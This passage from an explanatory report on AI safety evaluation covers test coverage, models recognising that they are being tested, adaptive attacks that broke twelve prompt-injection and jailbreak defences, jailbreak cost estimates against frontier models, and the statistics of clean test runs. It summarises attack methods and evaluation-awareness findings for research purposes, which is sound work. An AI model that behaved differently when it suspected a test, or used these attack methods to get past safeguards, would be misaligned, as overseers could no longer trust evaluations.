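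The learned cells are also limited by the training data. If that data has no examples of snow, no cell represents snow, and full coverage means only that the tests are about as varied as the training set. The same limit probably applies to newer methods that generate tests from learned representations, such as the one in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which is meant to produce inputs that are close to the training data but distinct from it.

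Mani, Sankaran and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, looked at where test images lie relative to the boundaries a network has learned between classes. They argue that a test set should ideally have equal numbers of images from every class and many images near the boundaries. When they rebuilt standard test sets this way, the accuracy of two popular networks fell by more than 70%. The drop suggests that the standard sets contained few hard cases. The rebuilt sets deliberately favour images on which the network is unsure, so accuracy on them is not an estimate of accuracy in use.

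### From artificial damage to collected data

For several years, the best-known ready-made list of conditions for image classifiers was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to photographs at five strengths. Byun and colleagues define the quantity that such a suite tries to estimate:

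corruption robustness = E over c ~ C of E over x ~ D of I[f(c(x)) = f(x)]

Here x is an image from the population D, c is a corruption from C, and I is 1 if the network f gives the damaged image the same label as the original and 0 otherwise. The difficulty is C, which should contain corruptions at their real-world rates. Those rates differ between a ship's camera and a warehouse camera, but a fixed suite tests both with the same mix. Developers can also train on damage like that in a public suite, and then a better score may not mean better performance on other kinds of damage.

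Later work extended the suites by making the damage more realistic or by collecting new data. *3D Common Corruptions* (2022), for example, thickens fog with distance. *WILDS* (2021) includes tissue slides from hospitals and wildlife photographs from camera sites that are absent from the training data. CIFAR-10.1 consists of new pictures collected to match an older set, CIFAR-10. When Byun and colleagues mixed it with artificially damaged images, the accuracy of their three networks fell from 72% to 69%, from 88% to 82%, and from 92% to 86%. Collected data avoid the question of whether the damage is realistic, but they cover only the hospitals and camera sites where someone collected them.

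### Conditions for language models and agents

For a language model, the conditions include the category of risk, the language and the length of the conversation. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a mailbox or a web browser, they also include the tools it can use and any memory it keeps from earlier sessions.

Suppose the developer of the 520-prompt test lists eight risk categories, five languages, three conversation lengths, four sets of tools, and memory on or off. That makes 8 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 960 cells and 183 pairs of values. The 520 requests are all single English messages to a model without tools or memory, so even if they include all eight categories, they cover only eight cells (0.8%) and 38 pairs (21%).

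The number of tests needed doesn't explain this gap. Covering every pair takes at least 40 tests, one for each combination of risk category and language, and 520 prompts would be more than enough. But each combination would get only about 13 prompts, too few to estimate its failure rate precisely.

Testing pairs of conditions may also be less adequate here than for cameras. The usual argument for small t is that accidental faults rarely depend on many conditions at once. But an attacker can search for a combination that works, such as a request in a less common language, hidden in an email, near the end of a long conversation.

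The inputs within a cell also vary. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which prompts under the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. A model may handle one group well and another badly.

Some cells also matter more because they come up more often in real use. Yu and colleagues multiplied a model's failure rate in each risk category by how common the category is in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 81% of test prompts for sexual content and 85% of those about violence and extremism. But sexual content made up 5.9% of the real conversations and violence 0.8%, so the estimated rate of unrefused requests was about ten times higher for sexual content (1.15% against 0.12%).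 The estimate is rough, because WildChat users are not a representative sample and real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the test prompts.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues wanted to know which risks published safety benchmarks cover. They searched preprints and the papers of major machine-learning, language-processing and fairness conferences for benchmarks related to safety, ethics, bias, privacy or attacks. They classified the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160 benchmarks, and the team continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each classification.

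They found 170 of the 210 benchmarks, or 81%, test only predefined risks with predetermined prompts, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 generate new examples of risks that people already expect, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts. Five test for problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers tend to overlook, such as dataset shift. Only two test for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The benchmarks are also narrow in form, since 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges and 89% use fixed data.

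The review has two other main findings. The first is that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate, which does not show how serious the failures are. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels. The second is that scores do not closely match the harm they are supposed to measure. A benchmark turns a broad idea such as safety into a set of prompts and then turns the answers into a number, sometimes just the share of refusals. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

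The researchers treat their counts as indications of trends, which seems right because they stopped when they found no new patterns instead of drawing a random sample. The 81% also describes individual benchmarks. A developer who runs thirty of them covers more than any one benchmark does, although thirty lists of English jailbreaks would cover little more than one list.

### When the model recognises the test

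Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that someone is testing it, and acts on that knowledge. Whether the situation looks like a test or like real use then becomes another condition in the grid. Recognisable tests sample only situations that look like a test, so they miss the conditions of use even if the tester adds more languages or tools.

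Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured this ability for the UK's AI Security Institute. They placed models in a simulated AI company, gave them research tasks and watched whether they would sabotage research on AI safety. They found no sabotage by any of the four models, which were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. But two of the models often mentioned that they might be in a test:

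| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 had lower figures, but when the researchers asked the models directly to tell the sabotage scenarios from real use, it did slightly better than Sonnet 4.5. A model can evidently recognise a test without mentioning it, so a count of mentions may understate awareness. The measurements don't show whether awareness changed what the models did. All four models date from 2025, and testers need to repeat the measurements on newer ones.

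Souly and colleagues identify the environment as one of two things that can reveal that a scenario is a test. They built on Petri, an open-source framework in which a second model plays the user and invents tool outputs. Without detailed guidance, this model sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake outputs. The researchers therefore inspected the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends to its model, and copied its tools and its way of managing long conversations.

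To check the result, they took tasks from their institute's own use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation. They then showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The simulation had become hard to tell from real use, at least for the kind of programming this one institute does.

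The task can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, and this is harder to fix. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests in the same improved environment. Souly and colleagues argue that the models' behaviour in the test will still be representative if the same suspicious tasks turn up in real use, because the models will be suspicious there too. This argument works only where testers know what real use looks like, and companies probably don't yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks that these tests imitate. The researchers also concede that a model might commit sabotage only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

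In Petri, the model that runs the test can go back and try a different approach when the tested model mentions a test, so the final version of the conversation may contain no such remark even if an earlier version did. Souly and colleagues therefore measure awareness of being tested in the final version, in any version, and as an average over all versions. A developer who reports only the figure for the final version can make a test look more realistic than it was.

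### Stating what was not covered

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks, or 34%, state explicitly which risks they cover and which they leave out. Such a statement can be short. For the 520 prompts it might read:

> We sent the model 520 single requests in English across eight risk categories, without tools or memory. These requests cover 8 of the 960 combinations on our list and 38 of the 183 pairs of settings. We did not test the other four languages, longer conversations, tools or memory. We did not check whether the model recognised the requests as a test. The list leaves out images and speech, which the product accepts.

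The last sentence of the statement is the easiest to forget, because a condition missing from the list does not show up in any percentage. Records of real use, complaints, incident reports and people who did not write the list can help to find such conditions.

A developer may say that some gaps in testing fall outside the intended use, for example because the product is only for English speakers. This is a fair reason to leave out other languages if the system detects and declines requests in them. If it answers Turkish requests in Turkish, then Turkish is a condition of use that the developer has not tested.

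## Whether the attack was strong enough

A test can cover every condition of use and still attack the model too weakly in each one. The developer with the 520 prompts sent them as plain requests and did not try to get around the model's refusals. A real attacker would try, so a clean result means little until the reader knows how hard the tester tried. Researchers have studied this problem longest with image classifiers, where they can define it exactly.

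### The worst permitted change

Suppose a tester allows every colour value in a picture to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which is hard to see. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst permitted change to each:

RA = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε of I[F(x′) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of pictures, yᵢ is the correct label of picture xᵢ, F is the classifier, and ε is the limit on the change (8/255). I is 1 if F's label is correct and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as wrong if even one change within the limit makes F mislabel it.

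Testers cannot try every permitted change to a picture. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take 17 settings (from 8 steps down to 8 steps up), the number of variants has nearly 3,800 digits. They therefore search for a harmful change and count the picture as robust if the search fails. Some of those pictures have a harmful change that the search missed, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

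For example, a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered pictures correctly. One attack fools it on 30 of the 90, so its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A second attack fools it on only 25, but these include 10 on which the first attack failed, so the figure drops to 50%. A third attack might lower the figure again but can't raise it.

### Defences that obstruct the search

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step it uses the network's weights to calculate the gradient, which is the direction of change to the picture that would increase the error fastest. It then changes the picture slightly in that direction and trims the total change to the permitted limit. PGD fails where small changes to the picture barely affect the error, because the gradient there gives it no useful direction, even if a picture with a much higher error is nearby.

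A designer can reduce a network's gradient to zero by accident. Suppose a classifier gives "car" a score of 2 and "van" a score of 1, which it converts into a 73% probability of a car. If the designer multiplies both scores by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the probability is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to 0. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence. The gradient was zero almost everywhere, so PGD achieved nothing. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness without changing the network's decisions.

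*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven obstructed the gradient. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some altered the picture at random, and some ran it through so many stages of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

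The researchers adapted their attacks to each obstruction and stayed within the limits that the defence's designers had set. They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and one partially, reducing it to 55%. (Some designers had combined their method with a second defence, and these figures are for the method alone.) The two defences that did not obstruct the gradient kept accuracies of 47% and 15%. Both used adversarial training, which means training the network to classify adversarial examples correctly. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that the obstructing defences had looked better than they were because the harmful changes still existed but were harder for the attacker to find.

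Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of an obstructed search. One is that an attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails, even though it could replace the car with a van. Another is that an attack without access to the network's weights does better than one with access. These signs don't appear in every case of obstruction. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, therefore warn against treating the absence of all five as proof that a defence is sound, which some researchers had begun to do.

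### A standard attack for image classifiers

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that its results would not depend on the skill of the person running it. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and two of these adjust their step size automatically. The fourth uses only the network's outputs, with up to 5,000 queries, so an obstructed gradient doesn't stop it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

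"Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks" reports results for AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. The paper also shows that PGD tends to stall after a few steps. Reporting "1,000 iterations" therefore doesn't show that the attack was strong, because most of those iterations may have achieved nothing.

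Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. One reason for caution is that designers can tune a defence until it withstands these four attacks and little else. An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, is harder to prepare for. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended adaptive attacks in their 2019 guidelines, along with a variety of attacks and a check that each search has converged. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular as a response to the guidelines but meets only part of them, since a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to each new defence.

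The main public ranking of robust classifiers, RobustBench, is based on AutoAttack (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). Its maintainers also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders to discourage designers from fitting their defences to the standard test, according to a copy of the project's description on the software index Ecosyste.ms. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the ranking shows the AutoAttack result next to the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated.

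*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the RobustBench figures in July 2026. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

| Pictures and permitted change | Models | Mean accuracy, no attack | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
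| CIFAR-100, each value by up to 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, each value by up to 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The total length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model under the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28%, so a nearly invisible change makes it misclassify about a quarter of the pictures. The newest entries date from 2024.

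Training for robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. The same model labels 93.6% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier without such training. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but Bunzel found that the 8/255 models were still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

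### Twelve defences for language models

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Gradients are a poor guide to changing text, which changes in whole words, and the attacks that use them are slow. One well-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers test defences too weakly, either with fixed lists of old attacks, known as static attacks, or with a general-purpose attack given little computation.

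Nasr and colleagues adaptively attacked twelve published defences. Some protect against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. The researchers had four methods: gradients, a model that learns from its successes and failures, an automated search that keeps improving its best attempts, and an online competition with more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose whichever they thought most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely fooled the judge.

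| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Adds markers or repeats the user's request | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
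| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks inputs with a hidden test task | bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on a static benchmark; the rate under adaptive attack was 96%. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues ran the static attacks themselves and got rates as low as 1%. Data Sentinel's developers also tried some adaptive attacks and reported that Data Sentinel missed almost none of them.

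Against MELON, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Much of the attack's success therefore came from searching harder rather than from knowledge of the defence.

On a selected set of cases, human attackers succeeded 100% of the time and the automated search 69%. But a case counted as a human success if any participant broke it, and several hundred people make many more attempts than one person would.

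The rates can't be compared between defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence the way its original paper did. The rates also don't show how hard the attacks were, since the attacker was deliberately given plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. That seems right for a defence that has to stop a determined attacker. A company that mainly worries about bored customers may accept a weaker defence, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. To choose between defences, a buyer needs to know how hard each one is to break.

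### The cost of a first failure

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers assembled 67 known jailbreak techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

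The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried every attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that area.

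| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found (estimate: above $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found (estimate: above $14,200) |

A test like the one with 520 plain prompts would probably have missed this difference. When Timm and colleagues sent their chemical and explosives requests without any jailbreak, every model refused almost all of them, including the two that later failed hundreds of times. The choice of attacks also mattered. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's.

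The $58 and $278 are averages: the amount the researchers spent on the model divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, so the cost to first failure is a more natural measure. Timm and colleagues estimate it roughly as

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

Suppose an attempt costs $0.02. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. If 5% of candidates pass and the attacker tests those on 95 more requests, each candidate takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. If one candidate in 100 is a universal jailbreak, the expected cost of finding one is 100 × 12.75 × $0.02 = $25.50. Timm and colleagues then raise the estimate if the working attacks are close variants, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different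 ideas.

The estimated cost of finding a first universal jailbreak was $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the area. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found none on either model.

The two measures can even point to different areas as a model's weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists cyber as the cheapest area to jailbreak on Grok 4.5, at $24 on average. By estimated cost to first failure, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas in which the random search succeeded, at $206. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just reached the 75% mark, either of which would raise the estimated cost to first failure.

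The dollar amounts also depend on what the researchers assume about the attacker. An attacker who skips the quick check on eight requests would pay about $6,200 for a first cyber jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of $581. All the estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

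### Two models with no jailbreak found

The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate, not an amount anyone spent. The search found no working attacks on either model, which would make the estimated cost infinite, so the researchers used the highest rate of working attacks consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding none. The result is the same for both models in all five areas, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It largely reflects how much searching FAR.AI did. Running more unsuccessful attacks would raise the figure even if the models stayed the same.

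The search also used only static attacks, and the 1,500 it tried are at most 0.0015% of the possible combinations. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses because of their cost, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Static attacks also made MetaSecAlign look nearly unbreakable.

"None found" refers only to universal jailbreaks. An attack that got harmful answers to half the requests in an area would not be counted.

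The automated judge may also have missed some successful attacks. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes on every attack, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only 67%, below the 75% mark. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since hundreds of attacks reached 75% in other areas where the judge also missed many jailbreaks. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may be partly due to the judge's errors. The miss rate for Claude and GPT models is unknown because the labelled sample contained no real jailbreaks of either.

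The researchers ran the first round on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that held, at a medium reasoning level and used higher levels for the others. They expect models to be easier to jailbreak when they reason less, so this choice should have made the two easier to break. (The Korean model A.X K2 showed the opposite pattern.) The same attacks also broke two other leading models hundreds of times, so the search was clearly not weak. These results are good evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist ordinary jailbreaks much better than the other two.

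It is much weaker evidence that they have no universal jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which FAR.AI's chief executive co-wrote a few days after the launch, describes the safeguards of frontier models as not robust because researchers consistently find ways round them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker reported real progress in robustness but said the team had jailbroken every model it had tried to test.

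### Proof instead of search

No search, however long, can show that a picture has no harmful change within the limit, but for some classifiers a mathematical proof can. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate rules out any harmful change within the limit. For the same classifier and the same permitted changes,

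certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a tester can certify 40% of the pictures and the best attack leaves 60% correct, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A better proof could raise the lower figure, and a better attack could reduce the upper one.

The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which works in three steps.

1. The system makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s.
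2. The classifier labels every copy, and the system outputs the most common label.
3. The tester uses the lead of the winning label to calculate how far the picture could change before another label might win.

Cohen and colleagues published the formula for the third step in 2019:

R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

R is the certified radius, meaning that no change to the input with a total length less than R can change the label. pA is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes, pB is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, z(pA) is about 1.28 and z(pB) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

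The formula works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so few votes can change. With a wider cloud or a bigger lead, the picture has to change more before the result can flip. The formula holds for every attack that stays within the radius, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is right. It applies to the voting system, so a company that uses the original network without the noise and the votes gets no guarantee. Each certificate covers only one picture, and only changes of limited total length. Even a harmless-looking 5-degree rotation of a photograph alters so many values that the length can easily exceed 0.64. The tester also estimates the vote shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence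 level, such as 99.9%.

Randomized smoothing scales well with network size because the tester only has to run the network, although each picture may need thousands of runs. It scales badly with picture size. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 3 of 255 steps. RobustBench allows 8 steps per value, which corresponds to a length of 1.74.

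An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius of 0.64, spread evenly, allows a change of less than half a step in each. To cover every change of up to 4 steps per value, the radius would have to be about 6.1. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, that requires noise with a standard deviation of about 4.8, nearly five times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything in such a picture. Even with shares of 0.999 and 0.001, the standard deviation would have to be about twice that range.

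Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes were large. Calculations for larger images suggest that smoothing alone won't make provable defences competitive on those images.

Proofs are even harder to get for text, because a tester can't add a little normally distributed noise to a word, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a reworded request is from the original. Proofs exist for narrow kinds of change, such as a limited number of added or swapped words, but none covers everything an attacker might write to a chatbot. The developer with the 520 prompts therefore has to rely on search.

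## How many tests are enough

A test that finds no failures also needs to include enough prompts. Suppose the developer's 520 prompts are a fair sample of the harmful requests the model will receive, each prompt is an independent trial, and the judge makes no errors. Even then, a model that rarely fails will often pass all 520, so zero failures don't show that the failure rate is zero.

### The highest failure rate a clean run allows

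If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the probability that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, a run of 520 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of being clean. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%. The conventional cut-off is the failure rate at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in 520 tests, it is 0.57%, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5,700 failures per million similar requests.

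When p is small, it is approximately 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, where ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who set it out in a medical journal in 1983 for trials in which no patient had suffered a particular side effect.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures per million not excluded |
|---|---|---|
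| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 299 | 1.00% | 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such test runs would produce no failures. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the reader had reason to believe before the test.

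Many evaluation reports use a different formula for error bars, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. With no observed failures it gives zero, so the report would read "0% ± 0%". Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise this formula for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that behaves better near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. For zero failures in 520 the choice hardly matters. As the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, both methods and the exact calculation give between 0.71% and 0.73%. (The 0.57% is lower because it comes from a one-sided bound.)

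### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper bound doesn't tell a buyer how much more confident to be after the test. For that, Kaur's preprint of July 2026 uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the clean result is for a risky model and for an acceptable one:

Λ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Here p₁ is the failure rate of the risky model and p₀ is the failure rate of the acceptable one. The buyer multiplies Λ by the prior odds that the model is risky. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety. Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁ because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports.

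A clean result is much weaker evidence against the risky model when failures are rare. If the risky model fails on 0.1% of prompts and the safer one on 0.05%, 520 prompts without a failure give Λ = 0.77. A buyer who thought the two models equally likely would lower the probability of the risky one from 50% to 44%. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives Λ = 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

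Λ is 0.77 partly because the two rates are close together. Comparing a failure rate of 0.1% with a model that never fails gives Λ = 0.59, which is stronger evidence but still not much. Halving is the right comparison if the developer claims to have halved the failure rate. A buyer who wants to know whether the model has a particular weakness at all could reasonably choose rates further apart.

Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean, independent prompts a given purpose requires:

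| Purpose of the clean run | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this failure rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds of the risky model fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds of the risky model fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Which row of the table to use depends on what is at stake. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Release is justified only if testing lowers those odds to 1 to 100, so the regulator needs the bottom row.

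The required number of tests grows in proportion to 1/p, so when p is small enough, no one can run enough of them. Kaur assumes a practical limit of 100,000 independent prompts. A clean result on a fixed list of that size can't even halve the odds of the risky model unless its failure rate is above roughly 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

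The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and automated testing may well make a million prompts affordable. But that would move the boundary by only a factor of ten, and collecting a million answers is easier than producing a million truly different prompts. An adaptive attack that usually breaks weak models and seldom breaks strong ones would provide more evidence per trial, although each whole campaign counts as one trial.

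### One failure against a clean run

With failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, exactly one failure in the 520 prompts would have multiplied the odds that the model is the risky one by 1.54. A clean run divides those odds by 1.30, so the single failure would be stronger evidence. Kaur calculates that the two results are equally strong when the risky model's rate is 0.133%, and that the clean run is stronger above that rate.

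Kaur uses this crossing point to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. The defence is weaker than it sounds, because above about 0.27%, one failure in 520 is no longer evidence of risk. A model that fails on 1% of requests would fail on about five of the 520, and one that fails on 0.5% would fail on two or three, so a single failure suggests a safer model. A single failure is therefore evidence of risk, but weaker evidence than a clean run, only in the narrow range from 0.133% to 0.27%.

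For the gravest harms, comparing rates may also be the wrong approach. No number of refusals can prove that a model is unable to give working instructions for a weapon, but a single success proves that it can, provided the tester can reproduce the result.

### What eight public test suites can detect

Kaur calculated, among other things, how likely eight widely used test suites were to detect that a new model fails on 0.5% of requests when the old one failed on 1%. The chance that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had a power of 22.6%, and HarmBench, with 400, had 18.7%. The largest suite, with 2,100 questions, reached 59.3%. To reach 80%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

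Setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate is easier than comparing two models. Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

Kaur assumed the same failure rates for all the suites, so the audit compares only their sizes. It can't show which suite is better. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless requests to test whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench has 2,100 multiple-choice questions. The figures do show that a developer who halves a 1% failure rate will usually be unable to prove it with one of these suites.

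All the bounds also apply only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. This would be expected of any list of attacks, and it doesn't show how closely the lists resemble what real attackers send. No large public collection of real attacks seems to exist for that comparison.

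### Prompts that repeat one another

AdvBench's prompts are far from independent. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured how similar they are in wording and meaning.

*Intent Laundering* counts over 45% of the prompts as near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Testing a reworded request is still somewhat useful, since a model may refuse one version and answer the other. But a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the second, so the tester learns less from the second.

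Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Kaur applies to test prompts:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 (no more than between groups) to 1 (always). The upper bound for the 520 clean prompts rises quickly:

| Group size m | Agreement ρ | Effective number of prompts | Approximate 95% upper bound |
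|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 520 | 0.57% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% |
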